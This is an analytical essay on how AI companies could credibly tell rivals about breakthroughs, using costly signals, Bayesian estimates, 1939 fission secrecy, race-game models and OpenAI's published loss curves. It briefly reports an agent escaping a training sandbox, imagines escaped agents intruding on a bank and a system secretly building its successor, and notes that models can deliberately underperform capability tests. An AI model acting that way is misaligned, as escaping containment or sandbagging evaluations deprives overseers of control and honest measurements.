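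A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive or risky for someone whose claim was false. Let B be what a speaker gains from being believed, h what the signal costs an honest speaker, and l what it costs a liar. The signal separates honest speakers from liars if

h < B < l.

Suppose the Californian company denies having the rumoured system and offers to let outside experts search its research computers. Being believed is worth $100 million to the company. If the denial is true, the search costs $1 million in staff time. If it is false, the search exposes a secret worth $500 million, so only an honest company would make the offer. But frontier companies have other secrets too. If the experts might also learn training methods worth $300 million, an honest company would not offer the search either, and outsiders could not tell whether its denial was true.

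In the autumn of 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to remove anything that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. A reader in Beijing still has to trust METR's account, which is more credible than Anthropic's own but less convincing than the evidence. Even the people who saw all the evidence were unsure how to interpret it.

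### Four messages

A company might falsely tell a rival that it has a breakthrough system to impress investors, recruit researchers or persuade the rival to give up. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists similar motives in ordinary research contests, such as signalling strength and driving out competitors who dislike risk. But a company that has the system can prove it by solving a problem whose answer is hard to find and easy to check. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 worked this way. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, describes about 17 million lines of code that Anthropic's mathematicians published with the model Claude. The code is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof, so people in Beijing could check it without trusting Anthropic.

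Demonstrating that a system can do AI research would take more care. The rival could send a small training problem and see how much the system improves the result in an hour. The deadline would have to be short, because otherwise a hidden team of engineers could do the work.

A company that is ahead gains by falsely denying a breakthrough, since rivals who feel safe will give it time to extend its lead. No demonstration can support the denial, because the company can always show a weaker model, so it would have to account for everything it does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing three kinds of figures: how much of a company's AI research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The computing figures would be especially useful to a suspicious rival, because if outside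 evaluators can match nearly all of a company's chips to projects they have seen, little computing power is left for a secret one. Evaluators could still miss a discovery that needed few chips, and technical tools for checking such claims are immature.

A company that says "We have it but will not use it" can prove that it has the system but not that it will keep its promise. A liar would hope that the rival relaxes while the system quietly builds its own successor. Even a sincere company may change its mind when a third competitor catches up. It can support its promise by visibly giving something up. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next model from November to January (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve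 later ones.

Rivals might eventually notice that the model is late, but a company with technical trouble would also be late and could call it restraint. Nobody outside can see the 14-day wait unless evaluators are watching. OpenAI has similarly said that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a training sandbox (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A sacrifice is good evidence only if the listener can see the speaker make it, and outsiders have little besides OpenAI's word for this one.

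Companies that deceive others about an accident usually do so by keeping quiet, but false reports are possible too. A government that used AI agents in a deliberate attack could blame a malfunction, or a company could exaggerate a danger to scare a rival away from a promising method. A true report is easier to believe because it admits a fault that may lead to lawsuits, which few companies would do without good reason, and because the receiver can often check it. If OpenAI's escaped agents had reached a Chinese bank, OpenAI could have sent the internet addresses the agents were using, and the bank's engineers could have searched their own logs for them. OpenAI could also have announced the minute at which it would shut the agents down. If the intrusion stopped on time, the bank would know that it was talking to the people who controlled the agents, but it still wouldn't know whether the intrusion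 was an accident.

### What a denial is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that the managers in Beijing think there is a 20% chance that the Californian company has crossed a dangerous threshold. They phone and ask. They expect a company that has crossed it to deny this 80% of the time, and a company that has not to deny it 95% of the time, since some companies refuse to discuss unreleased models whatever the truth is. The company denies it. By Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the chance that it has crossed the threshold is now

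(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.16 / 0.92,

or about 17%. The call has changed almost nothing, because liars and honest companies give nearly the same answer. A check helps by exposing some of the liars. If it exposes half of all false denials, the 0.16 in the formula becomes 0.08, and if it exposes nine in ten, 0.016.

| What the managers learn | Chance that the company has crossed the threshold |
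|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| The company denies it and nobody can check | 17% |
| The denial survives a check that exposes half of false denials | 10% |
| The denial survives a check that exposes nine in ten | 2% |
| The company refuses to answer | 50% |

If the managers still speed up whenever the chance is above 5%, only a denial that survives the stronger check would stop them. With these numbers, a check has to expose at least three quarters of false denials before it changes what they do. A weaker inspection could therefore reduce the Californian company's privacy without affecting the race.

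Honest companies can also fail a check. If the stronger check wrongly contradicts 5% of honest denials, about one in five of the companies that fail it will have told the truth. The managers would need to review a failed check before acting on it.

The answer depends on the figures, which are invented. If the managers think a company with the system would always deny it, a bare denial raises their estimate slightly, to 21%. Asking more people at the company doesn't help much either, because employees who all repeat the official line provide only one piece of evidence.

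Refusing to answer gives away the most. In the example, 20% of companies that have crossed the threshold refuse, against 5% of those that have not, so a refusal raises the chance that a company has crossed it from 20% to 50%. A company can avoid this by refusing all such questions from everyone, starting before it has anything to hide. The US Navy has long refused to confirm or deny that a particular ship carries nuclear weapons, so officials at a foreign port learn nothing from a refusal about the ship in their harbour.

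### The physicists who stopped publishing

Nuclear physicists learned how much a change in publishing habits can reveal. News that uranium nuclei could split reached the United States in January 1939. On February 2, Leo Szilard, who would later propose the small Soviet-American meetings at Pugwash, wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. He warned that if a splitting nucleus released more than one neutron, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. He wanted physicists to consider withholding such results from journals so that German scientists would not see them.

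Joliot-Curie's group published its evidence of released neutrons in March. Szilard and his colleagues tried again at the end of the month, this time with a definite plan for withholding papers. Joliot-Curie replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported on similar work. His group was also competing for credit, which probably made it less willing to stay silent. On April 22 it published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per fission, higher than the true figure but easily enough for a chain reaction. That month, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg wrote to the German authorities about the possible uses of uranium.

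The Americans gave up the plan and published too. They returned to it in 1940, after two Berkeley scientists reported the discovery of element 93 in the June *Physical Review* and British colleagues protested. The physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to which journal editors sent papers on fission, and authors agreed to delay publication. Szilard had meanwhile persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons and so would suit a reactor. In Heidelberg, Walther Bothe measured graphite in early 1941, got a discouraging result, and had no American figure to compare it with. The German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's error mattered, but withholding Fermi's measurement did keep useful information from a rival.

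The lack of published research also gave away the secret work. Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium occasionally splits without being hit by a neutron, but the Americans didn't respond to the result. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he visited a university library in Voronezh and looked through recent foreign journals. Papers on fission had disappeared, and the leading nuclear physicists weren't publishing on other subjects either. Flyorov concluded that these physicists were secretly working on a bomb, and that April he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to do the same.

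He was right, although Soviet spies had already obtained British documents on the bomb and probably did more than his letter to start the Soviet project. His reasoning was the same as in the last row of the table. He knew who ought to be publishing, so he inferred from their silence that they had something to hide. He could not learn from it how to build a bomb, so secrecy protected the method much better than the existence of the programme.

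In 1942, Georgy Flyorov inferred that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb because fission papers had disappeared from journals. A scientist in Beijing could find plenty of similar clues today. When a company says it has removed passages because they could accelerate competitors, it reveals that it thinks it has something that would accelerate them, though competitors learn less from this than they would from the passages.

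### Would it help to be believed?

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals its chosen safety level. If the AI isn't safe, there is a disaster and everyone gets nothing. A team that wins safely gets 1, and a team that sees a rival win safely gets 1 − e, where e measures its enmity towards the rival.

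Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's skill, and that the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − d. The other team would then get almost s − d instead of (1 − e)s, so it accepts second place only if

s ≤ d/e.

When e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. A leader who is ahead by 0.3 can then maintain a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

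Now suppose that neither team knows anybody's skill, including its own. If skill is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, and e is still 1, both teams choose full safety and there is no disaster. A team that cut its precautions would lose at least as much from the extra risk as it gained from a better chance of winning. But if both teams learn all the skill levels before they choose, the risk of disaster, averaged over all possible leads, is 42%. Armstrong and colleagues found more generally that the danger increases as the teams know more about each other's abilities and their own, a result they called surprising.

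In this model, the danger comes from close competition. A leader who is ahead by e or more can take every precaution, because the other team has no reason to chase it. News that a rival is out of reach would therefore reduce the pressure to cut safety work, while news that the rival is level would increase it. Even an honest denial of a breakthrough is risky, because managers in Beijing who had assumed they were beaten might learn that they still had a chance and cut their safety tests to take it.

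Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model races that the best-performing team can lose. They compare races in which teams know no one's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead almost guarantees victory. Learning each other's capabilities may help rivals avoid a close race if they are far apart, but may lead them to cut corners if they are close. News of a breakthrough could have either effect, depending on how large a gap it reveals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led to unsafe choices, so a lab that shares news of a breakthrough could make its rival less careful.

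The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once, so they cannot use what they know to reward restraint or punish cheating. Openness helps in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where two firms can change their development speed at any time, up to a fixed maximum, while safety research advances at a constant speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both firms race if the danger is low and hold back if it is high enough. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other.

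Secrecy makes holding back harder to sustain. Suppose that a firm's progress stays hidden for a time L, until it deploys its models. A cheat can move at full speed for that long before the other firm notices, and gains a lead of

L(1 − g).

If safety research moves at half speed and models stay hidden for six months, the cheat gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed work. Monthly reports from evaluators would cut that to about two weeks. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by admitting evaluators such as METR. They also think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, covers firms that cannot restart after stopping. If the danger is high, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. When they cannot observe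 each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to give in.

AI companies adjust their plans every week, which makes the newer model more realistic on this point. But it depends on both firms fearing the same disaster. If the managers in Beijing think the danger is small, or that it would mostly affect Americans, better information about the Californian company only helps them judge how fast they need to work to compete. The practical difference between the models is whether the news comes once or continually. From a single announcement of a breakthrough, a rival learns that it is behind but can't see whether the leader then slows down. Regular reports would let the rival slow down when the leader does.

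### OpenAI publishes its record

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI released the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Frontier companies rarely share such figures. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. If it gives the token that actually comes next a probability p, its loss on that token is −log p. Its score, also called log-perplexity, is the average loss over many tokens, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of one half.

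OpenAI measured its models' loss on internal computer code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) that an unreleased model had reached 0.732. By publishing the figures, OpenAI in effect told every rival at once that it had a better model than the public had seen. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, conceded that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

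METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), appeared two days later. It found that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since February, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. A rival can use METR's numbers to estimate when OpenAI will reach that range. Getting from 0.732 to 0.70 would take about 17 months at the old rate, but ten or eleven weeks at the new one. A laboratory that believed this would have good reason to hurry, which Pachocki did not intend.

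It might also have reason to wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, collected other researchers' reactions. Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape was a product of how OpenAI had measured it. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI admitted to testing on a small amount of text. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Rivals could still learn from the curve without knowing what the unreleased model can do. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the curve as evidence that pretraining was still improving. Like the French neutron findings of 1939, such a result shows competitors that a line of work is worth pursuing, even if it doesn't explain the method.

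### Can the measure be gamed?

Pachocki also wanted to use the score to set common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor what their models do. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would let the limits rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin pointed out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

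Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary on a Japanese news site, lists them. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. A company can shift its score by changing what it trains on or how it formats the test. A limit on loss would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

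The first drawback is serious for anyone who wants to use loss to show that no breakthrough has happened. GPT-4o and o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, both had a loss of about 0.904, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. In 2024, OpenAI could have truthfully told a rival that its loss had not changed while developing one of the most important advances of the decade. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3, another reasoning model, but scored 12 points lower on the index. Mowshowitz drew a similar lesson from the curve, which hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

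Companies also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one company's system divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,250, the first company reports a loss of 0.90 per token and the second 0.72. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on loss per token would make its models look closer to the limit than they are. OpenAI employees answered that it would be easy to adjust for this. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters, for instance, would work. The two companies also test on different private code, so for now outsiders can compare only how fast each curve falls.

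Even a fair score does not always rank models by how often they are right. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model gets the better score only if its accuracy rises enough to match its confidence. Suppose one model answers ten yes-or-no questions with 60% confidence each time and gets eight right, for a loss of 0.59. Another answers with 99.9% confidence each time and gets nine right. It is more accurate, but its single mistake raises its loss to 0.69.

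Gaming is harder to prevent when a company denies having a breakthrough than when it claims one. To prove "we have it", the company needs a low score. It could cheat by training on the test, but a neutral party could prevent this by choosing text that was still unpublished when the company trained the model. To prove "we do not have it", the company needs a high score, which it can get by making any model perform badly. Zach Stein-Perlman made this point in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, and expected that a company could worsen its score while keeping nearly all of the model's useful ability. Davidmanheim replied that most other measures would be even easier to game, but agreed that deliberately sabotaging the score would be trivial. A limit on loss has the same weakness, because a company that wants to cross it has a reason to make its model look worse than it is.

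Anthropic wants to combine several measures, covering a model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what worries the managers in Beijing. But a model can also deliberately do badly on a capability test, and a company can choose how to count the research its AI does, so somebody would still have to watch the company take the measurements.

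### Telling everyone or telling a rival

OpenAI's figures appeared on a Chinese technology site within about a day. A private message to one company in Beijing would have reached fewer people, who would have had to persuade their colleagues and perhaps their government that it was real. Publication also let strangers look for mistakes, and some raised the token problem almost immediately. A company that publishes false figures risks exposure by any employee who knows the true ones. The recipient of a private message lacks these checks and has to consider that the company may be telling someone else a different story.

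Publishing also raises fewer legal problems. Export rules do not cover published information, and a company that announces a figure publicly is less likely to appear to be colluding with a competitor than one that phones the competitor about it. But making an agreed limit on training public does not make it lawful.

When an American AI company publicly announces a breakthrough, it is also addressing its investors, its customers and Congress. Chinese readers who already think that American companies use safety to protect their market may see a chart of falling loss as an advertisement. A public statement also has to leave out whatever would help attackers, and its author can't answer every reader's doubts. In a private conversation, the company can admit to a failed experiment or explain an odd result, and the other side can ask what it has left out.

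Public disclosure and a private channel can support each other. A Californian company could publish its model's loss curve, and its engineers could privately tell their counterparts at a laboratory in Beijing how they divided the text and how much of it they used. Each laboratory could then choose a passage the other had never seen, and a neutral organisation could run both models on both passages. The engineers in Beijing could confirm that the published curve was accurate for the model they tested, but they would still not know whether the Californians had withheld a better one.
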